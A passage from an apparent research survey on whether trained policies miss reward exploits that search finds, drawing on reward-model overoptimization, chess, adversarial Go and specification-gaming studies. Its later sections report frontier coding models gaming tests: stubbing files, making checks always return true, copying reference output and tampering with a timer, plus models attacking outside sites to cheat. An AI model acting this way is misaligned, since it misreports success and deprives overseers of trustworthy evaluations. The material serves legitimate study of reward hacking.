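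The difference between rich and scarce sets fits the explanation that exploits spread across prompts. When there are many kinds of exploit, each success helps on only a few other problems. In a scarce set, a policy also samples fewer rewarded hacks.

Smoothness could still play a part. In a mixed set, the model has to identify the checker and choose the matching exploit, which is a conditional rule. If it could not tell the checkers apart, using one trick everywhere would beat honest solving only if the trick worked on a larger share of problems than the model solved honestly, which was about 8% in the prompted test. A model that read the hints well could gain from a much rarer trick. Slow learning of this distinction would produce the same failure on scarce sets as a shortage of rewarded samples, and the experiment does not separate the two.

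In the other cases, smoothness explains little. Six models missed even the simplest exploit in the arithmetic game, which was to replace the test, and about 190 examples were enough to change the outcome for the two larger Qwen models among them. Missing knowledge, a low starting propensity and too few samples are enough to explain such misses. To show that smoothness adds a delay, an experiment would have to keep the number of rewarded hacks per step constant and vary only the complexity of the condition for using them.

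A planted loophole is also easier to find than an unknown one. In the arithmetic game, the model has to return the test file with every answer, so the exploit takes only one edit. The LeetCode prompt in *SimHack* names the function that the model has to replace, and EleutherAI wrote hints into its problems. Researchers who study hacking also have a reason to keep the models and tasks that produce it. EleutherAI, for example, turned to GPT-OSS after finding it hard to get Qwen3 to hack.

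The short runs bias the results in the opposite direction. Wu and Tang's runs drew only about 51,000 samples each. Developers of frontier models can draw far more samples, and their models already encode much more information about how test software works.

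## Trained policies and direct search compared on the same objective

A planted loophole can be used to test whether a policy learns an exploit, but not to measure how much reward the policy misses. Researchers can estimate that by comparing the rewards that a trained policy and a search procedure achieve on the same objective. They have done this with reward models for language, chess and Go.

### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

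The simplest search procedure for a language model is best-of-$n$ sampling. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this leaves the model unchanged. The procedure optimizes separately for each prompt, so it is a form of direct optimization.

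To compare this with reinforcement learning, researchers usually measure how far each method moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The measure is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows when the new policy often gives answers that were rare before. A policy that always gives an answer that $\pi_0$ gave once in 1,000 attempts has a KL divergence of $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

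For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the distance. Let $x$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given answer. Ordinary answers are spread evenly over $x$ from 0 to 1, while the best of $n$ has density $nx^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. Putting this density into the formula gives

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Best-of-n sampling moves at most 1.8 nats from the starting policy with 16 samples, 5.9 with 1,000 and 10.0 with 60,000. These figures come from a formula that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives as an upper bound. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples.

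### Two ways to optimize one reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized the same imperfect reward models with a policy gradient method and with best-of-n. A reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for human judgement and supplied the true score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized these proxies and tracked the true score.

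With both methods the true score rose and then levelled off or fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the true score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where each method has its own fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The best-of-n formula passed a real test. The researchers chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. If both formulas held far enough out, best-of-n would lose its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

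Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, than direct search did for the same improvement. It also had to move further before the true score fell. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard two methods have optimized, so the greater distance doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning protects against exploits. A policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the true score but still increase the KL divergence. Each training step starts from the policy the last step produced, so these irrelevant changes can build up.

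Later work agrees that best-of-n uses KL divergence efficiently. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites findings that it often beats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in win rate at the same KL divergence. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a variant with a randomly drawn number of samples comes very close to the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence.

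The proxy score is a better measure for this comparison because both methods optimize it. If smoothness kept a trained policy away from exploits, the policy should have a higher true score than best-of-n at the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike on this measure. Reinforcement learning did slightly worse at first, needing a larger rise in proxy score to match the true score of best-of-n, but its true score later reached a higher peak. The first result counts against the smoothness argument and the second mildly supports it, but neither suggests a large difference in how much the methods exploit the proxy.

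Policy size also made little difference to how much the policy exploited the proxy. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, probably because it started out better. But their true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true score was nearly the same for both. The critics' prediction that larger networks would exploit a proxy more did not hold in this test, although it covered only two sizes.

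A newer result concerns how much true reward any method can get from a given reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling that depends on $K$, the permitted KL divergence, and $M$, the number of human comparisons available for training the reward model. In their simplified setting, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

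where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the second term, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the ceiling, and it risks optimizing the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly. Increasing $pM$ from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 27%.

The proof covers every policy that learns from the same comparisons, whether by training or by search, but the experiments did not include a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues used up to 300,000 comparisons and found that a curve of this shape closely fitted both best-of-n and a method that reweights the starting policy's answers according to their proxy scores. The theory treats the true rewards of different answers as unrelated, so it leaves out the similarity between answers that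 the smoothness argument relies on.

All these comparisons use a weak form of search. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy writes, so with 1,000 samples it will almost always miss a one-in-a-million exploit. Policy-gradient training starts with the same limitation, but it can shift the policy towards rarer answers or make it lose answers the original model could produce. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) found that after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, best-of-n gave worse results for large $n$, much as Yue and colleagues found with pass@k. The paper proposes fixing this by training directly for the best score in a group of $k$ answers.

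### Rare outputs with extreme scores

Whether very rare answers matter depends on how high their scores can go. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and studies the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Very large errors are then rare but not negligible.

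A limit on KL divergence can fail in this case. Suppose the proxy reward overrates some worthless answers by $t$, and a policy gives those answers with probability $10/t$ but otherwise behaves exactly as before. Its average proxy reward rises by about 10, while its true reward does not improve. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends on how rare those answers were under that policy.

| Size of the error, $t$ | How often the policy exploits it | KL divergence if the starting probability is $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it is $e^{-t}$ (light tail) |
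|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same extra proxy reward while staying very close to the starting policy by using a more extreme exploit less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If the proxy's error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the KL penalty lets the true reward grow without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit.

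The result also depends on the error's tail when the optimizer accepts random outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, as the threshold rises, the benefit goes to zero if the error is heavy-tailed and grows without limit if it is light-tailed. The error's distribution can therefore matter more than the choice between training and this kind of search.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. In the second row of the table, the starting policy gives the worthless answers once in a trillion attempts, so their rarity alone would almost certainly keep a policy gradient from sampling one. A reward with an upper limit, such as pass or fail on a test suite, also rules out the extreme case.

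Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores for Llama's texts roughly followed a bell curve.

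A stronger search was also run, because sampling rarely reaches the extremes. It used the gradient of the Starling reward model to choose which tokens to replace. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The Llama model would almost never write that sequence, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, as much as best-of-n with 1.7 million samples. Its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Direct search therefore found high-scoring text that a trained policy would miss, but the policy would lose very little average reward by missing it.

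These results may not hold for other reward models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. The reassuring theorems also require errors to be independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues doubt is the case in practice.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. One version is

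$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This quantity stays at about 4.6 in both rows of the heavy-tailed example, so limiting it would stop the policy from moving to rarer and rarer exploits. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on reward models, stronger versions of this penalty kept proxy and true reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

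Their theory also covers best-of-n with heavy-tailed errors. With bell-curve errors, the largest of $n$ errors grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from 10 to 1,000 samples raises it by a factor of about 1.7. With one of the heavier tails they study, it grows as $(\log n)^2$, so the same increase in samples raises it by a factor of 9, which makes more search much more dangerous.

### Chess without search

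Chess allows a cleaner measurement because a strong engine can supply a nearly perfect answer for each position. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the engine Stockfish 16 to rate every legal move in positions from 10 million online games, then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these ratings. In play, the network rates each legal move once and the program picks the highest-rated move without looking further ahead.

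The next table compares this network with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing themselves. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 higher than an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points. To solve a puzzle, a player must find the entire winning sequence.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without search | 2299 | 95.4% |
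| Stockfish, its teacher | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer also reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. That rating comes from a different pool of players, as do the ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela that *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes, so subtracting one from another would be misleading. In the shared tournament, search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, enough to score about 96% against its policy network alone.

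Later networks without search are stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows one finding the only drawing move in a difficult position, so these networks can sometimes find a solution that depends on a single move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a network called BT4 beat a player rated above 2100 in all five games. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid calling such networks "grandmaster" because the evidence comes mostly from fast online games and matches between programs.

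To measure where BT4 fails, Miłosz and colleagues tested it on positions with a forced checkmate in one to five moves. They counted a position as solved only if every move preserved the mate.

| Forced mate in | Solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

A longer mate offers more chances to go wrong. The last column roughly corrects for this by dividing each success rate by the one above it, on the assumption that a correct first move in a mate in five leaves a position about as hard as the average mate in four. Even with this correction, a single move becomes less reliable as the mate gets deeper.

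Deep mates are hard for several reasons, so this does not show that narrowness causes the failures. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) give more direct evidence from a smaller Leela network. They read off the move it would choose after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the middle layers favoured the winning move and the final layers replaced it with a safer one. In their general set, 57% of these "forgotten" puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the puzzles the network solved.

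Giving up a piece is usually a bad idea, so preferring safe moves is a good rule with rare exceptions. The network also applied the rule to some of the exceptions, as the smoothness argument would predict. But it had learned those exceptions. Sandmann and colleagues found that the network still represented the later moves of the winning line. When they adjusted its internal activity to weaken the preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

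Miłosz and colleagues also tried to improve BT4 with 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning through self-play. In one version, the network went from solving 77% of mates in four to solving 81%. They then looked at 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network had chosen a wrong move, and found that the right move had been its second choice in 71% of them.

| Original probability of the right move | Positions | Share that training corrected |
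|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21% to 22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

Training mostly turned near misses into successes, which agrees with the evidence on propensity from language models. The run was short, so a longer one might recover some of the rarer moves. The network trained on its own games, so the puzzles tested whether the improvement carried over to new positions.

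Chess shows how much reward a trained policy can miss, but not whether missing it is good, because winning is the true objective and the narrow solutions that the network misses are good moves rather than exploits.

### The adversaries trained against KataGo

In Go, researchers have looked for winning strategies that self-play overlooked. KataGo is a very strong open-source program that combines a neural network with a tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained new networks to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

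The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

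The search budget in the next table is the number of visits, or steps, that KataGo's search makes before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| Defender | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022 | No search | 100% |
| KataGo in 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, after practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
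| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The last three rows come from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. After that, the original adversary almost never won, but retrained adversaries succeeded with slightly different rings. Similarly, after the nine rounds of attack and defence, the final defender beat the earlier adversaries but not a new one trained against it with 26% as much computation.

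Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which analyzes the board by combining local patterns, by replacing it with a transformer. The weakness remained. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may explore too little.

People who think training misses exploits can point to KataGo, which trained for over 15,000 GPU-days without learning to carry out the ring attack or to stop it, even though the attack won nearly every game. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have removed the weaknesses that are easy to find.

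The adversary that found the ring attack was also a neural network. It learned in much the same way as KataGo, with less computation, but it was rewarded for beating KataGo specifically. Both networks were biased toward smooth functions, so that bias cannot explain why only the adversary learned the attack. Self-play probably gave KataGo little reward for exploring the attack, because its opening moves are poor in ordinary Go and the adversary loses even to amateurs.

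The adversary's situation is closer to the usual worry about proxy rewards, because KataGo acted as the evaluator and the adversary earned reward by finding a flaw in it. The strategy was hard to find but not narrow. Many versions of it worked, and one of the researchers learned it from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

The adversaries combined a policy network with 600 steps of search per move, in which they consulted KataGo's network to predict its replies. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits, but only 13% without its own search. The network had learned part of an exploit but needed search to use the exploit reliably. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of an amortization gap at an exploit, although training had prepared the network to work with search.

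The defender's results show that direct search that depends on a learned evaluator can miss whatever that evaluator misjudges. KataGo still lost games even with 10 million visits, because its search used the same network to evaluate the positions it reached. In most games that it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

### How large the gap is

In chess, the gap is small on ordinary puzzles and large on the hardest ones. BT4 fails to solve 6% of all puzzles but 40% of those rated 2400 or above. Larger networks and better training reduce these failures. In experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, the share of unsolved puzzles fell from 11.1% with 9 million weights to 5.5% with 136 million and 4.6% with 270 million.

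For the smoothness argument to hold, the gap must close last at the narrow solutions. Two methods of further training BT4 give some evidence that it does.

| Version of BT4 | All puzzles failed | Puzzles rated 2400 or above failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 40.0% |
| After self-play | 5.1% (down by 17%) | 37.3% (down by 7%) |
| After practice on puzzle solutions | 3.2% (down by 48%) | 32.1% (down by 20%) |

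Failures fell by a smaller proportion on the hard puzzles in both cases. Training on puzzle solutions also made the network a much weaker player overall, lowering its rating by about 258 points. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this drop to training on positions unlike those in the network's own games. The drop also illustrates a drawback of using the same weights for every position, since learning more of the exceptions harmed ordinary play.

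The gap between trained policies and search is therefore larger for hard solutions, and the forgotten sacrifices suggest that exceptions to general rules are part of the reason. But puzzle ratings reflect how often people fail, which depends on both how deep and how narrow a solution is. No comparable experiment has measured the gap separately for exploits and honest answers of equal difficulty. The concern about proxies applies directly to reward models, and there training and best-of-n exploited the proxy to a similar degree.

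If the chess results carry over, trained policies would mainly miss exploits that require several precise steps with no chance to check the result in between. Replacing a test function takes a single edit, so it is more like a mate in one, which BT4 misses about six times in 10,000. Even with a longer exploit, a coding agent can run the tests between attempts.

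## Exploits observed in simulators, frontier training and deployed models

Networks have also found many exploits that nobody planted. The early cases come from video games and physics simulators, where the exploit was often a bug the researchers did not know about.

### A bug in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play the Atari game Q*bert, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. They used an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to a network's weights instead of its actions. Each round, it made 798 noisy copies of a network with 1.7 million weights, scored each copy on one game, and moved the weights towards a weighted average of the best 50.

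One trained network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know, the game never advanced to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to almost a million points.

The exploit often failed when the start changed. The network got a low score from 22 of 30 starts, which differed in how long the character stood still at the beginning (up to 30 steps). If the bug was available from every start, the network had a very large amortization gap in those 22. But legitimate strategies could be just as fragile. The best network for Breakout scored quickly by knocking a hole in the brick wall and shooting the ball through it, but from other starts it lost with only a few points.

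An evolution strategy favours flat optima in weight space. This one also weighted the copies by the rank of their scores, so the top copy always received about 8% of the weight in the average, however large its lead. Training still found the bug, but not reliably. Of the three main runs on Q*bert, one averaged about 263,000 points, which is consistent with a network that triggers the bug in about a quarter of its games. The other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

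### Late discoveries in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) used a policy gradient method to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders got a reward when the seekers could see none of them, and the seekers got the opposite reward. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but got no direct reward for doing so.

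| Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to reach the shelters |

The researchers expected the locked ramps to be the last stage. To surf, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs onto the box, grabs it and rides it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is not touching the ground.

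The exploit appeared 270 million episodes after the last of the expected strategies. That order seems to fit the smoothness argument, but at least part of the delay has a simpler explanation. Before the hiders locked the ramps, a seeker could use one to jump into the shelter, so surfing would have added little reward. Surfing also takes several steps in the right order, so the seekers would rarely have done it by chance.

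Varied training made such discoveries more likely. All six stages of strategy appeared when the walls, objects and starting positions changed from game to game (the sixth was a defence against surfing), but only two appeared when these were fixed. If training on many situations made a network overlook unusual tricks, the varied games should have produced fewer of them. Baker and colleagues describe tool use as a hard exploration problem, and varied layouts probably put the agents within a few steps of something useful more often.

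The hiders also found an exploit that required a narrow range of actions. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 surprising cases, that the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The agents chose their movements from a fixed set of forces, so training did not smooth the reward across nearby actions the way Gaussian noise does for many robots.

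### Larger networks and sudden switches

Unlike the two studies above, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether bigger networks exploit more. It used nine flawed proxies in four settings: traffic control, a simulated COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. It varied the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

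In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journey times, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

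The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of them it fell abruptly, because networks beyond a certain size switched to a different strategy, which made the drop hard to predict from the behaviour of smaller networks. These results support the critics' prediction about scale more clearly than Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments, which compared only two policy sizes.

Smoothness does not explain why the smaller networks missed the traffic exploit. The exploit was to stand still, which is about as simple as a policy can be. The smaller networks instead learned the intended behaviour, merging, which is more complicated because it requires responding to the positions and speeds of nearby cars.

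Pan and colleagues also changed how precisely a traffic policy could set its acceleration. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Atari game Riverraid, training on another flawed proxy raised the true reward at first and then lowered it.

Larger networks did not always do worse on the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which earned a high proxy reward.

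### From simple tricks to hidden signals

Many of the exploits Dharna and colleagues collected are simple and work everywhere. In one StarCraft II experiment, agents learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well, so the reward rose. In another case, researchers at OpenAI optimized a language model too far against a score for positive text, and the model steered stories towards a wedding party regardless of how they began.

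Other cases required a rare sequence of events. In the dungeon game NetHack, one standard training task is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent with extra rewards for what a language model judged to be progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of games, but without leaving the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. This made the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing appearance. When a neighbouring monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

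Earlier training methods in the same environment had missed this exploit. The researchers suggested that the new rewards led agents to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, the earlier agents missed the exploit because they seldom reached the events it depends on. Once an agent had eaten the mold, it could get the reward by standing next to a monster and waiting, which requires little precision.

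In a closer comparison, OpenAI's researchers trained networks to imitate human Minecraft players, then rewarded them for obtaining items on the way to making tools. A player could make an item appear without crafting it by clicking it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless but still triggered the reward. A policy that had learned from a broad collection of human play adopted this exploit and never made even a basic pickaxe. The researchers think a policy that had learned from the first few minutes of play avoided the exploit because it already knew how to craft properly. As in *Countdown-Code*, whether the policy adopted the exploit depended on its earlier training.

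One case outside reinforcement learning bears directly on spectral bias. In an experiment with aerial photographs and maps, CycleGAN, which translates images from one style to another and back, was rewarded for producing realistic maps and for recovering the original photograph from each map. A proper map leaves out most of the photograph's detail, so the network encoded that detail in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern that people could not see. In one example, it turned a roof with black dots into plain grey and then recovered the dots perfectly.

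Gradient descent can therefore learn an exploit whose output contains very fine detail. The loss probably helped, because it fell with every bit of detail the network recovered. However, a fine pattern across an image is different from a policy that changes abruptly between similar situations, since the same method of hiding detail may have worked for every photograph.

A policy can also exploit steep directions in a learned evaluator, where a small change in input changes the output sharply. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a small controller to play inside the imitation. The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which does not work in the real game. It had access to the imitation's internal state as well as the picture on the screen, which made the flaw easier to find. An ordinary policy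 trained on a reward model usually has no access to the reward model's internal state.

### Frontier models in training

Frontier models are the most capable models from the leading AI companies. Outsiders usually cannot inspect their training, so much of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts.

OpenAI researchers described one such training run in 2025, in which a model had to edit incomplete code until all the tests passed. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, a forum post from the same year, recounts one attempt. After an error involving the data library Pandas, the model wrote a stub, a placeholder that does none of the real work. It then replaced 19 other files with stubs until the tests passed.

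*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One passage considers making a verification function always return "true", and another points out that the tests only check a return value, so the model can skip the actual work. Rogero wrote the review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. The quotations show models finding exploits during ordinary training, but not how many attempts it took.

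Controlled experiments can better show what a model needs before it learns an exploit. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave models knowledge of coding exploits, either through synthetic documents, such as invented blog posts and research papers, or through a description in the prompt. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on tasks where those exploits worked.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated this work at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used the same three kinds of exploit as Beigi and colleagues, such as exiting before the tests ran. The document version gave the models about 70,000 documents.

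| Source of knowledge | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion weights | GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that described the exploits and forbade them | Learned to hack in most settings | Learned to hack in most settings |
| Documents only | Both models learned to hack | Neither model learned to hack |
| Documents and prompt | Both models learned to hack | Both models learned to hack |

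The two GPT-OSS models are one of the few clearly documented cases of training missing exploits. Tests before reinforcement learning showed that the documents had taught the models how the exploits worked, but had mostly not made them more likely to hack unless the prompt encouraged it. The same models learned to hack when the prompt mentioned the exploits. The network, the reward and the loopholes were the same, so smoothness cannot explain the difference, but the models' propensity to hack can. OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models to behave as assistants, whereas the Olmo models began this experiment at an earlier stage of training.

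Golechha and colleagues had to make several changes before hacking appeared consistently. They chose harder problems, of which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. For the models that had only read documents, they sampled more answers per problem and raised the limit on how much one update could increase an answer's probability. These changes reduce competition from honest solutions or help a rare successful hack spread, as the theory of sampling would suggest.

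### Measured rates in frontier models

Published hacking rates for frontier models range from 1–2% in one evaluation to 95% in another. Most figures in the next table come from Rogero's review, and the same forum post gives the figure for OpenAI's o3. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Cursor makes a coding tool, and Transluce is a research organisation.

| Evaluator | Model and tasks | What the evaluator counted | Rate |
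|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on two sets of software and AI research tasks | Attempts that included some reward hacking | 1% to 2% |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark | Attempts that included some reward hacking | About 80% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark | Successful solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| Transluce | Coding sessions with real users | Sessions with severe false claims of success or weakening of oversight | Nearly 2% |

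These figures show how much the rate of cheating depends on the tasks. A model has many more chances to cheat when it can find the answer online or when the test has an obvious weakness. The figures count different things, so they do not show a trend.

Instructions against cheating had little effect on a model in one METR test from 2025. The model hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 80% when told not to cheat. It hacked in 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer probably intended, and in 70% when asked not to "reward hack". All the published rates are multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 attempts, and the differences could be due to chance.

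Evidence on whether more capable models hack more often is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also generally hacked more on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except among Claude models, but they hacked less on another benchmark, SpecBench. METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Rogero cites a finding that models that do not hack on standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, so it may have less to gain from an exploit even if it is better at finding one.

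In the most serious recent case, in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked several targets, including Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Rogero reports that OpenAI had earlier continued to train models that were exploiting one of its internal systems, which would have reinforced that kind of behaviour.

### Search at run time

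A one-pass policy can use an exploit only if its weights already make the right action likely. A reasoning agent that plans, tries and checks is closer to direct optimization, and it can reach an exploit the network has never produced.

Suppose an exploit has five steps and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If it must write out all five without feedback, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts. If it can check each step before moving on, it needs about ten tries per step, or 50 in all. A single long session could then find an exploit too rare for a small training run to sample in one pass.

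An attempt by o3 shows how such a search can proceed. METR asked it to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software first ran a reference solution and then timed the model's program. The model wrote code to copy the reference solution's output and labeled this a "cheating route" in a code comment. The first version failed because of a programming error, which the model fixed on its next try. It later tampered with the timer so that it could record any speed.

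The forum post contrasts these cases with earlier ones, in which agents trained by trial and error stumbled on exploits that were simple or took a long time to learn. It attributes the difference partly to newer models being more capable and partly to reinforcement learning, which has made them more persistent and more inclined to think about how evaluators will judge their work.

A model that searches for exploits during a task doesn't have to store each one in its weights. Suppose 1,000 repositories each have a different flaw in their tests. A network that had to produce the right exploit for each repository in one pass would need a very intricate function, but one that reads the tests, looks for a weakness and tries it can use the same procedure everywhere. Spectral bias makes the intricate function harder to learn, but it does little to stop the network from learning the procedure, because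 the search supplies the details of each exploit. Each success also reinforces the procedure, so what the model learns on one flaw can help it find another.

Some evidence suggests that training strengthens a general tendency to favour what the grader rewards. Rogero cites an experiment in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research tested o3 in cases where human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed.

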